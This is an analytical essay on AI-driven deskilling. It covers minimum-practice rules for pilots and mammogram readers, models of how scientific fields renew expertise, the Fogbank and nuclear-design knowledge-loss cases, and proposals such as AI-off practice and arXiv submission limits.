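Some regulators require professionals to do a minimum amount of the work and stop them from practising alone if they do less.

In the US federal regulations (eCFR), *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. An approved simulator counts. *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience* requires other pilots to have made three of each in the past 90 days before they can carry passengers. To fly on instruments in cloud or poor visibility, they must also have made six instrument approaches in the past six months and completed some other exercises.

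Doctors who read mammograms in the United States must read at least 960 in 24 months, under eCFR's *§ 900.12 Quality standards*. England's breast screening programme requires 5,000 a year. *Guidance on reporting breast images from home*, which the government updated in August 2025, repeats that figure. English readers must read more than ten times as many mammograms a year as American ones to do much the same job.

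| Who | Minimum practice | What the number seems to rest on |
|---|---|---|
| US airline pilots | 3 take-offs and landings in 90 days | Convention |
| US pilots carrying passengers | 3 take-offs and 3 landings in 90 days | Convention |
| US pilots flying on instruments | 6 approaches in 6 months | Convention, though research on forgetting supports having a limit of months |
| US mammogram readers | 960 mammograms in 24 months | Convention |
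| English mammogram readers | 5,000 mammograms a year | Expert opinion, with some support from later data |

Research has influenced the pilots' rules in a general way. Casner and colleagues see the lesson of the 1971 experiment reflected in the rules, which let a pilot flying alone by sight go almost two years without practice but set a limit of six months for flying on instruments, which takes more thought. But that experiment tested only a single break of four months, so it can't show that six approaches are enough and five are too few. *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills* argues that regulators still need more research before they can base standards for pilots' manual practice on science. The 90-day rules also count take-offs and landings, which depend heavily on the hand-eye skills that last best. Airlines have to train and check their pilots in other ways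 too.

The American requirement for mammograms has no obvious basis in performance either. When the US government proposed its rules for mammogram readers in 1996, it acknowledged in the Federal Register that no national standard or continuing test of competence existed for reading mammograms. Canada had a similar benchmark of 480 a year but has since raised it to 1,000, according to the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs*. Most countries require between 2,000 and 5,000.

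England's 5,000 also began as expert opinion, but researchers have since compared it with results. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) analysed three years of records from 759 English readers, covering 6.1 million women. It estimated that readers called back 5.8% of women for more tests if they read 2,000 mammograms a year, 5.3% at 5,000 and 4.5% at 10,000. Readers with more practice therefore raised fewer false alarms, but they found about the same number of cancers, 7.6 per 1,000 women. They also missed fewer of the cancers that a colleague caught on the same mammograms, about 0.5 per 1,000 women at 15,000 a year and 1 per 1,000 at 2,000. This is harder to interpret, because it also depends on who the colleague was and how the service settled disagreements.

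Results improve gradually as people read more mammograms, with no sudden change at the 5,000 minimum, and 42% of the readers in the study read fewer than that. The records also leave out cancers that women discovered between screenings, so they may hide some harm from too little practice. Practice may not cause the improvement, since services may give more mammograms to the people who are already best at reading them. The researchers also could not adjust for years of experience.

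The rules also set out how people who fall short can requalify. An airline pilot who misses the 90-day limit makes three take-offs and landings while a check pilot watches, including one with a simulated engine failure. An American doctor who has read too few mammograms reads up to 240 under supervision. Neither has to train from the beginning, which makes sense if people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

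### When AI takes 44% of the reading

These minimums were set before AI could read mammograms, and AI could push many readers below them. Interim results from the Swedish trial mentioned earlier showed that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer. AI can cut this much reading because two people normally read each mammogram, and it can make many of the second readings unnecessary. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that, among the trial's roughly 106,000 women, radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it.

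Suppose a radiologist reads 8,000 mammograms a year and the workload falls by 44%:

8,000 × (1 − 0.44) = 4,480

This is 520 below the English minimum of 5,000. The calculation assumes that the service screens as many women as before, keeps the same number of readers, and spreads the cut evenly among them. On these assumptions, anyone who now reads fewer than about 8,900 a year, which includes most English readers, would drop below the minimum. The typical consultant radiologist in the 2021 study read about 5,500 a year, which would fall to about 3,100.

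The result depends heavily on the size of the cut. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* describes an analysis of past NHS scans in which using AI as the second reader reduced the number of human readings by 32%, from 288,616 to 195,983. A cut of that size would leave the same radiologist with about 5,400 readings a year, which is above the minimum. The result also depends on which standard you use, since even 3,100 a year is more than six times the American requirement.

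A service could avoid the problem by having fewer readers. If 100 radiologists each read 8,000 mammograms a year, 56 could do the remaining work and keep as much practice as before, but the other 44 would have none. English services already have to consider readers' practice when they share work, because a service can take on another's mammograms only if its own readers will still meet the minimum, according to *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*.

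Reading fewer than 5,000 mammograms a year would not necessarily do much harm. If practice causes the differences in the English records, a radiologist who went from 8,000 a year to 4,480 would, in every 1,000 women, call back about six more and find about the same number of cancers. But those records come from people who read without AI. Someone who reads 4,480 mammograms with the AI's marks on the screen may get less practice from each one, and the rule counts mammograms the same whether or not they were read with AI.

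### Why scientists can't borrow these numbers

A minimum of 5,000 mammograms or three landings makes sense because one mammogram or landing is much like another. Research tasks vary far more, and no three experiments are a reasonable sample of biology. In one month a biologist might design an experiment, clean a dataset, referee a paper on an unfamiliar method and work out why a sample was contaminated, so it is hard to say what a regulator would count. If every paper refereed counted as one, people could meet the target with short papers that use a method they know well, and lose the ability to judge anything else.

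Slow feedback makes the problem worse. England's programme requires its readers to have access to later results from pathology or surgery, so they can find out whether a suspicious shadow was cancer. A referee who wrongly approves a paper may never learn of the mistake. Practice without feedback can make people faster and more confident without making them more accurate, so a scientist might need more practice than a radiologist, or a different kind.

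Science also has no agreed measure of competence. The English researchers could ask whether 5,000 was a sensible number because the programme records what each reader recalls and finds. If scientists had to spend 200 hours a year on their own research, the illustrative figure invented earlier, nobody could tell whether those who did only 100 were any worse.

Some of the pattern probably applies to scientists. Mental skills seem to fade faster than manual ones, and the loss becomes serious over months rather than days. So a scientist who has handed all data analysis to an AI for two years has probably lost something, even if nobody can say how much.

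### How to measure it in scientists

England's breast screening programme offers a model for checking skill. Its mammogram readers take part in external quality assurance schemes, and every year the programme compares their results in those schemes with their results in real screening, according to its *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*. The comparison matters because people may behave differently when they know that no patient is at risk.

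To test scientists, researchers could collect papers with their data and code and plant one serious flaw in half of them. The flaws should vary, from a mistake in the code to a measurement that reflects the shape of the sample instead of the material. The other half should be sound, because a referee who rejects everything will catch every flaw. In the English records, people who read more raised fewer false alarms, while the number of cancers they found hardly changed. A test that counted only the flaws people caught could miss that kind of benefit.

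The test should also measure separately the steps that the pilots' failures revealed: noticing that something is wrong, checking it against other evidence, and working out the cause. Each person should judge some papers without AI and others with an AI review that is sometimes wrong, so that the test measures both lost skill and automation bias.

To find out how much practice people need, researchers would have to vary it. They could randomly assign volunteers to do their own data analysis for no days, one day or four days a month, and test how well they judge research at the start and then each year for several years. This would be more convincing than comparing scientists who still analyse their own data with those who don't, because the better analysts may be the ones who carry on, which was also the problem with the English study. The results would show how well people judge research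 after different amounts of practice, so a field could choose a minimum with some idea of how much skill it would lose.

This would take a lot of scientists' time, but it is feasible. Suppose scientists who keep practising find 60% of the planted flaws, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 50% among those who stop. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, they would need each group to judge about 385 flawed papers. If everyone were equally skilled and judged 20, that would take about 20 scientists per group. People differ, so a real study might need two or three times as many. Each scientist would also judge 20 sound papers, so at an hour per paper, every round of testing would take each of them a full working week.

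To check the test against real life, as the breast screening programme does, journals could include a few of the planted papers in the ordinary work of referees who had agreed to this in advance. Researchers could also track the real papers the same people had refereed, to see whether the ones they doubted were the ones that later failed to replicate. That would take years, but it would show whether scientists who do well on the test are also better at judging research.

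## How many practising scientists does a field need to renew its expertise?

A field can run out of good judges within a few decades if it stops training new ones, even if all its current scientists do enough research to remain good judges themselves. The working experts would not notice any decline in themselves, and their referee reports would be as good as ever until they retired.

### Counting trainees

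A small model with invented figures illustrates how many trainees a field needs. Say the field wants 3,000 competent judges and each has a career of 30 years. About 100 retire every year, so the field needs 100 new ones. If half of all trainees stay in the field, 200 people have to start training each year. If training takes six years of hands-on work, the field has 1,200 trainees at any time:

(3,000 ÷ 30) × 6 ÷ 0.5 = 1,200

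This assumes that people who leave do so at the end of their training.

| What changes | Years of training | Share of trainees who become competent judges | Trainees needed at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 50% | 1,200 |
| AI shortens training | 4 | 50% | 800 |
| Half of those who stay never become competent | 6 | 25% | 2,400 |
| Both | 4 | 25% | 1,600 |

AI could plausibly shorten training, since trainees would spend less time on chores. But trials of learning with AI suggest that people can finish their tasks while learning less from them. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, fear that AI could produce a generation of scholars who can use the tools of science but cannot question them. They offer no data and say they intentionally exaggerated the risks.

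The people running a field could easily mistake the situation in the last row of the table for the one in the second. They would see trainees finishing in four years, cut the number of trainees to 800, and still fill 100 posts a year. If only half of those new hires were competent, the field would gain 50 competent judges a year and lose 100. It would have 2,500 competent judges after ten years and 1,500 after 30, with all 3,000 posts still filled.

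In the model, a field can also train fewer people and still have as many who can judge research. Some of the people who leave are competent and go because there is no job for them. If all 200 who finish each year could judge research and the field needed only 100, it could halve its intake and keep everyone who finished. It would then need only 600 trainees, but it could no longer pick the best of those who finished.

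Stopping training and restarting it later is harder. If the field took no trainees for ten years, the people already in training would keep the number of judges steady for the first six. The field would then lose 100 judges a year for a decade, leaving 2,000. To recover within another ten years, it would need 200 new judges a year instead of 100, which would require 2,400 trainees. At the low point there would be 1.2 trainees per judge, three times the usual 0.4.

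Small specialties are more fragile than the field as a whole. Collins's experiment with the gravitational-wave physicists suggested that even astronomers in the same department may be poor judges of a neighbouring specialty. If the 3,000 judges belong to 75 specialties of 40 people, each specialty needs 16 trainees and gains four new judges every three years. If new judges arrive at random times, a specialty will gain none in about a quarter of years. The supply could end if one laboratory closes or one supervisor stops taking students.

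### What weapons designers could forget

Nuclear weapons design is a real specialty of about this size. The sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers in the mid-1990s, and that the number was falling as people retired. They had interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the American weapons laboratories. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that if design stopped and experienced designers taught nobody new, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

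Their best evidence is that countries saved little time by copying. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the Americans were about to test. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, but they needed four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

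Lack of know-how caused only part of the delay. As Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated. No one can say how long the Soviet bomb would have taken without Fuchs. Mackenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly, so the skill that disappears is making a sophisticated weapon and being confident that it works.

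Confidence that nuclear weapons will work is a form of judgement, and the United States has had to maintain it without test explosions since 1992. The country relies instead on computer simulations, laboratory experiments and inspections of ageing warheads. The designers whom Mackenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that human judgement was still necessary, even with simulation programs of up to a million lines. They may well be right, but as designers they were not neutral on the question.

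In 1992 the physicist Ray Kidder argued for replacing old nuclear weapons with identical copies of designs that had already passed their tests. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, the United States instead lets its weapons change as it refurbishes them, and relies on its scientists to judge whether they will still work. Kidder's plan would have needed less judgement, because nobody would have had to decide whether a change was safe. The same approach can't work for science, because its purpose is to find things that nobody has tested yet.

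In 2015 Congress also set up the Stockpile Responsiveness Program, which gives staff practice in designing and developing weapons and aims to pass experience from older designers to younger ones. Designers at Livermore told the institute's writer that they had great confidence in the stockpile. But without explosive tests, nobody can compare the judgement of people who trained on them with that of people who trained on simulations.

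### The missing impurity in Fogbank

Making the materials for a weapon also takes know-how. When the United States began to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, it found that it could no longer make Fogbank, a classified material in the warhead. The US Government Accountability Office reported in March 2009 that officials had kept few records of how they made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The problem added $69 million to the cost of the refurbishment and delayed it by at least a year.

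Los Alamos described the solution in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* the same year. Engineers had reconstructed the old process, but the product still wasn't right. They eventually found that the process depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients. Modern suppliers cleaned that ingredient more thoroughly, which removed the impurity. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had never known that the impurity mattered, so better records or interviews with retired staff might not have helped. But if production had never stopped, the first bad batch would have shown that something in the supply had changed.

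Fogbank is therefore evidence that a field can lose knowledge that none of its members knew they had, and that people can recover such knowledge at a price a government could easily afford. The people who recovered it had two advantages that a scientific field might lack. They knew what good Fogbank was like, so they could tell when they had failed, and they were competent chemists and engineers who had lost only one process rather than a whole discipline.

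Weapons design differs from science in other ways. Secrecy keeps weapons designers few and stops them publishing, whereas thousands of laboratories around the world share most scientific methods. A country that gives up a science can usually send students abroad to learn it. The most important difference is that nobody was making Fogbank while the knowledge disappeared. If AI takes over a field, the experiments continue, and AI systems may know more about them than people ever did. The history of weapons can't show whether people can then learn from those systems what they used to learn from older colleagues.

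*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons programme, along with the loss of its materials, its institutions and the meaning people attach to it. Besides skilled people, a science likewise needs money for training and experts who have a reason to take on beginners.

### Who the novices learn from

Experts often take on novices because they need the work done. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, builds an economic model of this arrangement. People spend the first half of their working lives as novices and the second half as experts. Each expert runs a project with *N* routine tasks. Machines can do *I* of these, and novices do the remaining *N* − *I*. A novice acquires exactly the same skill as the expert they worked for.

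Novices have no savings, and nobody will lend them money for training because a lender cannot repossess know-how. They pay for training by working for less than their labour is worth. A doctoral student on a small stipend in a famous laboratory does much the same.

Each expert who takes novices needs more than one, so there are too few novices for every expert to train some. The least skilled experts get none and their methods die out, while the best experts each train several successors. This selection raises output in every generation by a factor of (*N* − *I*)^θ, where θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest.

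In one of Ide's examples, *N* is 2.7, *I* is 1 and θ is 0.5. Each expert trains 1.7 novices, and output grows by about 30% a generation (1.7^0.5 ≈ 1.30). Then machines twice as productive as novices take over more tasks, raising *I* to 1.5. Output immediately rises by 68%, but each expert now trains only 1.2 novices, so growth falls to about 10% a generation. Three generations later, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines.

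Every novice in this example still has a job and gets hands-on practice. The damage happens because the best experts take fewer novices, so more novices have to learn from weaker experts. A field could therefore keep all 1,200 of its trainees and still decline if its best laboratories replaced students with AI.

Ide also made a rough estimate for the United States. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks would reduce annual growth in output per person by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% by about 0.35. With 30% automated, output would be about 7% higher after ten years and about 20% lower after a century. Ide says this is not a forecast. The estimate leaves out new kinds of junior job and any speedup in innovation from AI, and the second omission is large given AI's recent results in mathematics.

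Several things could reverse the result:

- *Experts take on more projects.* If supervising a machine takes much less time than supervising a novice, a senior scientist might run five projects instead of two and need more students in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI points the other way.
- *AI creates new work for novices.* Checking AI-generated analyses might be such work, if people learn enough from it.
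- *Somebody else pays for the training.* Experts replace novices too readily in the model because novices can't pay what a place with a top expert is worth to them. A fellowship could supply some of that money, so science is better placed than banking or law, where trainees mostly pay with their labour.

An AI that gives novices expert advice helps people who were badly trained, but gives novices less reason to seek good training.

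The assumption that people learn by working beside experts has some support. Ide cites research at a large American company in which younger software engineers got more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. The model assumes only for convenience that learners acquire exactly their mentor's skill. It also measures output, and a generation could produce a lot with AI while becoming worse at judging it.

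### When people stop bothering to learn

Even with good mentors available, people may decide that learning is no longer worth the effort. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model what happens to a community's knowledge when they do. Their argument starts from four assumptions:

1. Good decisions need general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge.
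2. When people work to understand their own case, they also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. They get no reward for this, so they ignore it when deciding how hard to work.
3. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.
4. AI gives advice about the particular case. As the advice improves, people gain less by working the case out for themselves.

Good advice helps each person today, but it also leads people to add less to shared general knowledge. The next generation then has less to build on, so it gains less from its own effort and puts in even less.

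A formula describes how the stock changes. If *X* is the stock of general knowledge, *E* is what people's effort adds to it, and *D* is how much the world changes between generations, then:

1 ÷ (next generation's *X*) = 1 ÷ (*X* + *E*) + *D*

If *X* and *E* are both 5 and *D* is 0.1 (invented values), the right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the next generation's stock is again 5, and effort exactly replaces what goes out of date. If AI reduces *E* to 3, the stock falls to about 4.4 in the next generation. It would settle at about 4.2 if effort stayed at 3, but effort falls further because it is less worthwhile when there is less general knowledge.

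Whether this decline stops depends on how much people reduce their effort when the reward for learning falls. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, the stock of general knowledge settles at a lower level. If it reduces effort by more than 4%, there is a tipping point, and a community that starts below it loses all its general knowledge. Once the AI is accurate enough, every community loses it, wherever it starts. The 4% threshold comes from the mathematics of the model, and nobody has measured how strongly scientists' effort responds to the reward for learning.

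Collapse is less likely when people share what they learn more effectively and, surprisingly, when the AI's advice is less accurate. The policy summarised by MIT Stone Center starts with a temporary moratorium on AI agents, so that people can rebuild their stock of knowledge, and then permanently limits how accurate the AI's advice can be. This would be hard to defend in a hospital, where patients would suffer now to protect knowledge that others might need later.

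The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is no longer true of science. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an AI that makes its own discoveries, as it can in fields such as mathematics where a computer can check the results. The stock of general knowledge then never falls to zero. AI's discoveries even encourage people to learn, because they have more general knowledge to apply, and only tailored advice discourages them. So an AI that proves a new theorem and an AI that tells a referee whether to accept a paper could have opposite effects on how much people learn.

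Science also differs from the model in how it rewards people. The model fits Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for little reward, and where activity has fallen as people turn to AI. Scientists build their careers on adding to public knowledge, so they have a reason to continue. But they are rewarded for publishing, and if AI lets them publish without learning much, that incentive no longer protects their ability to judge research.

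In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Each generation makes its decisions and disappears, leaving only the shared stock of knowledge, so no older people are around to teach younger ones. Robbins argues that including overlapping generations would change the main results about when knowledge is stable. Teachers could slow a collapse, but they can only pass on what they learned. If the next generation of teachers learned less, the protection would last about as long as the careers of people who trained before AI.

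In both models, people respond to AI in ways that make sense for them but harm their successors. In Ide's model, experts offer fewer good training places, while in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, people put less effort into learning. More fellowships would help with the shortage of places but might do nothing to increase effort.

### Are junior posts disappearing?

Some evidence, mostly from business, suggests that AI is already reducing junior hiring. Ide reviews several studies. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms which adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment was unaffected. Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors found a relative fall of 16% in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, with no matching fall among senior staff. Other researchers found fewer entry-level vacancies in exposed occupations,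 and similar job losses in the United Kingdom.

The findings are mixed. Johnston and Makridis found that employment and wages rose for younger workers as AI spread, although Brynjolfsson and co-authors suspect that the pair's data were too coarse. In Brazil, AI seems to have displaced young people in office jobs and helped those in production. In Denmark, chatbots spread widely and changed people's tasks but had little measurable effect on their earnings. None of these studies shows where the displaced juniors went, which matters most in Ide's model.

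Many of the recent losses of doctoral places in the United States have an obvious cause other than AI. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation offered 1,000 graduate research fellowships, about half as many as the year before, and added 500 in June. That spring UMass Chan Medical School withdrew its offers to new doctoral students in biomedical science, citing uncertainty over federal funding. Attributing these losses to AI would badly overstate its effect.

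In the trainee model, a lost place has the same effect whatever the cause, but the cause affects whether the place is likely to return. If a government cut the budget, it can restore it, and laboratories will then want students again. If laboratories no longer need students' labour, more research money may go to computing instead.

The two causes can also work together. A professor whose grant shrinks by a third may have to let somebody go, and may pick a student rather than the senior technician partly because an AI can run the analyses.

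Researchers could separate the effects of AI and funding cuts by comparing fields that lost similar shares of their funding but differ in how much of a junior's work AI can do. Suppose junior posts fell by 20% in computational biology and by 12% in a branch of biology that depends on fieldwork. If junior posts in the two fields had followed similar trends before, the extra eight percentage points would be a reasonable first estimate of AI's effect. A second comparison, in a country that had not cut its science budget, would help rule out other explanations.

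Researchers would also need to record what the remaining trainees do. A doctoral student who spends six years approving an AI's analyses and one who spends six years doing lab work each fill one of the 1,200 places, and universities count them the same way in their enrolment figures.

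## Which proposals would keep experts in practice, and would they work?

A field can fill all its posts and still lack people who can judge research if AI does the work that researchers used to learn from. Several proposals would give some of that work back to people by reserving time for it, including it in training or redesigning the AI. Others would slow the flow of AI results or set rules for the people who check those results.

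### Days without AI

Doctors have made the most concrete proposals. In letters about the Polish colonoscopy study, Levartovsky and Kopylov call for regular sessions in which trainees work with the AI off, formal tests of competence, and extra teaching on serrated polyps, which look different from ordinary adenomas. Van de Sande and colleagues want qualified doctors to practise without AI too, either in routine work or on a simulator. They also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, since good results with the AI on could hide a decline in unaided skill.

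The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that training sessions would be enough. If AI caused the fall in detection, it did so even though the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, which is far more practice than training sessions would provide. However, detection did not fall among the Japanese doctors, who also worked both with and without AI. Sessions might work better if doctors got feedback, for example by searching recorded colonoscopies and then seeing which growths they had missed, but nobody has tested this.

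In AI-off sessions with real patients, doctors can miss disease that AI would have helped them find. Suppose a doctor does 500 colonoscopies a year, 50 of them without AI, and AI raises the share of patients in whom the doctor finds an adenoma from 25% to 30%. The doctor would then miss adenomas in two or three patients a year that AI would have helped to find. The true number could be lower. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues point out that many observational studies have found no benefit from AI, although randomised trials have.

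Fifty procedures a year are also too few to test one doctor's skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 unassisted procedures from before the change and 800 from after it. At 50 a year, the second 800 would take 16 years. Pooling the results of 16 doctors would give an answer in one year, but it would not show which doctors had declined. Recorded cases would test individuals better, because every doctor would search for the same growths.

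Scientists could practise without AI and put no patients at risk. A statistician might analyse one dataset a month by hand, compare the result with an AI's analysis and work out why they differ. The comparison would give quick feedback, though not about mistakes that both had made. The main danger is that busy scientists would skip the practice. Few of the airline pilots in the simulator study ever practised without automation, which suggests scientists would need something like the pilots' minimum-practice rules.

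### The European endoscopy curriculum

*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, is the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's training curriculum for doctors who use AI. At least 90% of the experts who voted supported each of its six statements. Under the curriculum, doctors should be competent in standard endoscopy, understand the basics of AI, and get practical training with approved systems. They should also know about automation bias and similar problems, and should not rely on AI alone. Hospitals should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after introducing AI.

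The six statements do not include AI-off sessions, although Kopylov helped write both the curriculum and the letter that proposed those sessions. All six are based on expert opinion because the task force found no relevant prospective studies.

Monitoring is the part most likely to reveal deskilling. If results got worse, a hospital could remove the AI. Mori and colleagues also suggest that hospitals might need a washout period without AI to see how using it has affected doctors' abilities. This would help distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a temporary lapse in effort, but patients would go without a possibly useful tool during that period.

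The curriculum does not specify when trainees should start using AI, which is the most important question for never-skilling. It requires basic competence from anyone who uses AI, but makes no recommendation on whether trainees should gain that competence before AI enters their training.

*Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training* (Lei, Marlicz and colleagues, 2026) argues against withholding AI from trainees. It compares AI to a scope guide, a device that helps trainees steer the tube. Trainees learn to combine the guide's display with what they see and feel, and can adapt when the guide is absent. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a scope guide doesn't search for growths, and searching is the skill that AI might erode.

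Their more promising idea is simulators in which the trainee and the AI disagree. The trainee would have to decide when to trust the AI, then learn who was right. The mammogram readers did badly in this situation, and practising without AI could not have taught them to handle it. But if the simulated AI is wrong too often, it could teach *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to ignore an AI's good advice after seeing it make mistakes. Mori and colleagues found no study of whether training can improve how doctors interact with AI, so the idea is untested.

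### Reproducing known results by hand

Doctoral students could reproduce published results by hand before they use AI on new ones. A student of epidemiology might get the raw data and the research question from a published study of a heart drug, but not the analysis. The student would clean the data, choose a model and write the code without AI, then explain any difference from the published estimate. Having that estimate to compare against would give the student feedback within weeks, which is unusual in research. A supervisor could include a few studies with known flaws, so that students learn not to assume published answers are correct.

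There is only indirect evidence that reproducing results by hand makes doctoral students better judges of research. Programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned more without AI, but they worked for only about half an hour, and nobody has tested whether doctoral students judge research better years after the exercise. A university could find out by randomly assigning students to do the exercise with or without AI, then later testing how well each group spots planted errors.

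If the exercise took three months, it would use about 4% of a six-year training. In the imaginary field with 200 new trainees a year, each year's trainees would spend a combined 50 years on it. Laboratory exercises would cost more because they need materials and instruments, but they would teach students things about samples and equipment that they can't learn from a dataset.

Students could defeat the purpose of the exercise by looking up the published answer and adjusting their analysis until it matched. The benefit could also fade within months, as it does with physical skills, so one exercise in the first year may not be enough.

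Students and supervisors also have little reason to spend months on results that nobody can publish. Mol suggests that if AI companies make most of the major discoveries, universities can concentrate on education and deep understanding instead of competing with them. If they don't, Mol fears, a small educated elite with smart computers will run society, and hardly anyone will be able to verify what they say. That is a good argument for funding practice, but universities would have to stop judging young scientists mainly by how much they publish.

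### Assistants that ask questions

Another approach is to change the AI so that its users do more of the thinking. Mol has a command that makes an AI assistant ask questions instead of giving straight answers. In one example, Mol asks why an equation for particles that collide and stick together contains a factor of ½, and the assistant asks for Mol's best guess. The ½ is there because the equation adds up all the ways to make a particle of a given size, which counts most collisions twice. For example, it counts a collision between particles of sizes 2 and 3 once as 2 and 3 and again as 3 and 2. Someone who works this out is more likely to notice double counting in another equation.

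Mol uses the command only when it is important to understand the answer. This saves time, but a beginner may not know which answers those are. The command is also easy to stop using. Most people in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues wanted answers rather than hints from their chatbot, so many students would probably turn the questions off unless their university prevented it.

The best evidence on such tools comes from the Turkish school. Students who used the guided tutor avoided the harm done by the open chatbot, but they scored no higher on the exam than students who used books and notes. A questioning assistant may therefore make AI safer for learners without making them better judges than they would have become without AI.

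Richardson and colleagues want researchers to assess how people and AI systems work, as well as what they produce. Their proposed "process audits" would rate the people and the AI systems on seven features of skilled work, including whether they make and revise attempts, tolerate uncertainty and answer objections. An audit of a student working with an assistant might show that the AI made every attempt and the student only approved the last one. Audits would take much more effort than marking a finished paper, because somebody would have to record and examine how the work was done. It is also unknown whether people who score well on these features are better at finding errors.

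Most AI systems for research leave little of the process to people. Emami and colleagues list 19 such systems. Seven take feedback from people mainly after the work is finished, and only four let people step in at any time. Emami and colleagues want designers to preserve the practice that scientists learn from.

Their own small experiment suggests why designers may be reluctant. They gave ten research tasks to an agent built on GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. When they encouraged the agent to consult a user, it asked one question. When they told it to ask before every action, it asked 92, and its score fell to 0.24, from 0.39 when it asked no questions. The "user" was only an automatic message telling the agent to continue. The experiment shows that interruptions can lower an agent's score, but not what a knowledgeable scientist would have contributed.

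### Making a person explain the result

Journals could refuse to publish an AI's result until a person has explained it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* suggests that mathematical organisations and funders might require people to describe the central arguments that automated tools produce. They might also require a formal proof where appropriate, or outside review before submission.

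This would give people practice in digesting proofs, which mathematics needs anyway, but it could be very slow. At an assumed 20 pages a day, which is not a slow pace, one person would need 3,000 working days, or more than 13 years, to read the 60,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The requirement is practical for such a proof only if people can find its central arguments without reading most of it.

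An author could also sign a description that an AI wrote. To prevent this, a journal could question the author in person, much as Tao would expect authors to be able to give an expert-level talk. But a good talk, like Collins's answers about gravitational waves, would show that the speaker understood the argument, not whether they could have found a mistake in it.

The declaration also calls for public research laboratories, funded and run independently of industry, to study automated mathematics. These could employ mathematicians who choose questions for their depth, even if those questions don't suit a company's AI. But the staff would keep their skills only if they did mathematics themselves, and a public laboratory could hand that work to AI as readily as a private one. The laboratories would also need a lot of computing power. Mol, who wants scientists to have AI that doesn't depend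 on large companies, concedes that openly available models are still slower and less capable than the best commercial ones.

Where such alternatives are not good enough, the declaration asks mathematicians to consider whether their values are worth a delay in getting results.

### Should people leave some problems unsolved?

Some mathematicians would go further and reserve certain problems for people. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues against this in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants people to stay able to understand and explore mathematics, but he does not want problems left unsolved for people's sake.

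Juhász imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure with AI in a few weeks but prefer to run the experiments themselves because they would learn more. Nobody would accept that, and mathematics has uses in cancer research too. Reserving problems for humans does harm if the problems matter to the public, and if they don't, mathematicians will struggle to explain why anyone should pay them to do the work. Juhász adds that people can study the new techniques in a readable AI proof, and that most solved problems lead to deeper questions.

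Juhász asks those who want to exclude AI to name a public benefit that would justify doing so. One such benefit would be keeping people who can judge later research. Even in the cancer example, somebody must be able to tell a real cure from a false one.

There are better ways to train experts to judge AI research than reserving unsolved problems for humans. A student can try to prove a theorem from 1950 without reading its proof, while everyone else goes on using the theorem. The student loses the excitement of being first and doesn't have to wonder whether the statement is true, but a supervisor can restore that uncertainty by mixing in some false statements. Reserving problems would also be hard to enforce, because a single company could end the arrangement by publishing a solution.

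### Limiting the flow of papers

On 1 October 2026, arXiv, the server where scientists in many fields post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, or about 22 per 100 papers.

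The limit adds to an earlier penalty. Authors risk a year's suspension if they submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026). This gives them a reason to check, but the penalty applies only when the evidence is incontrovertible. An author could check every reference and still not notice a badly chosen statistical model.

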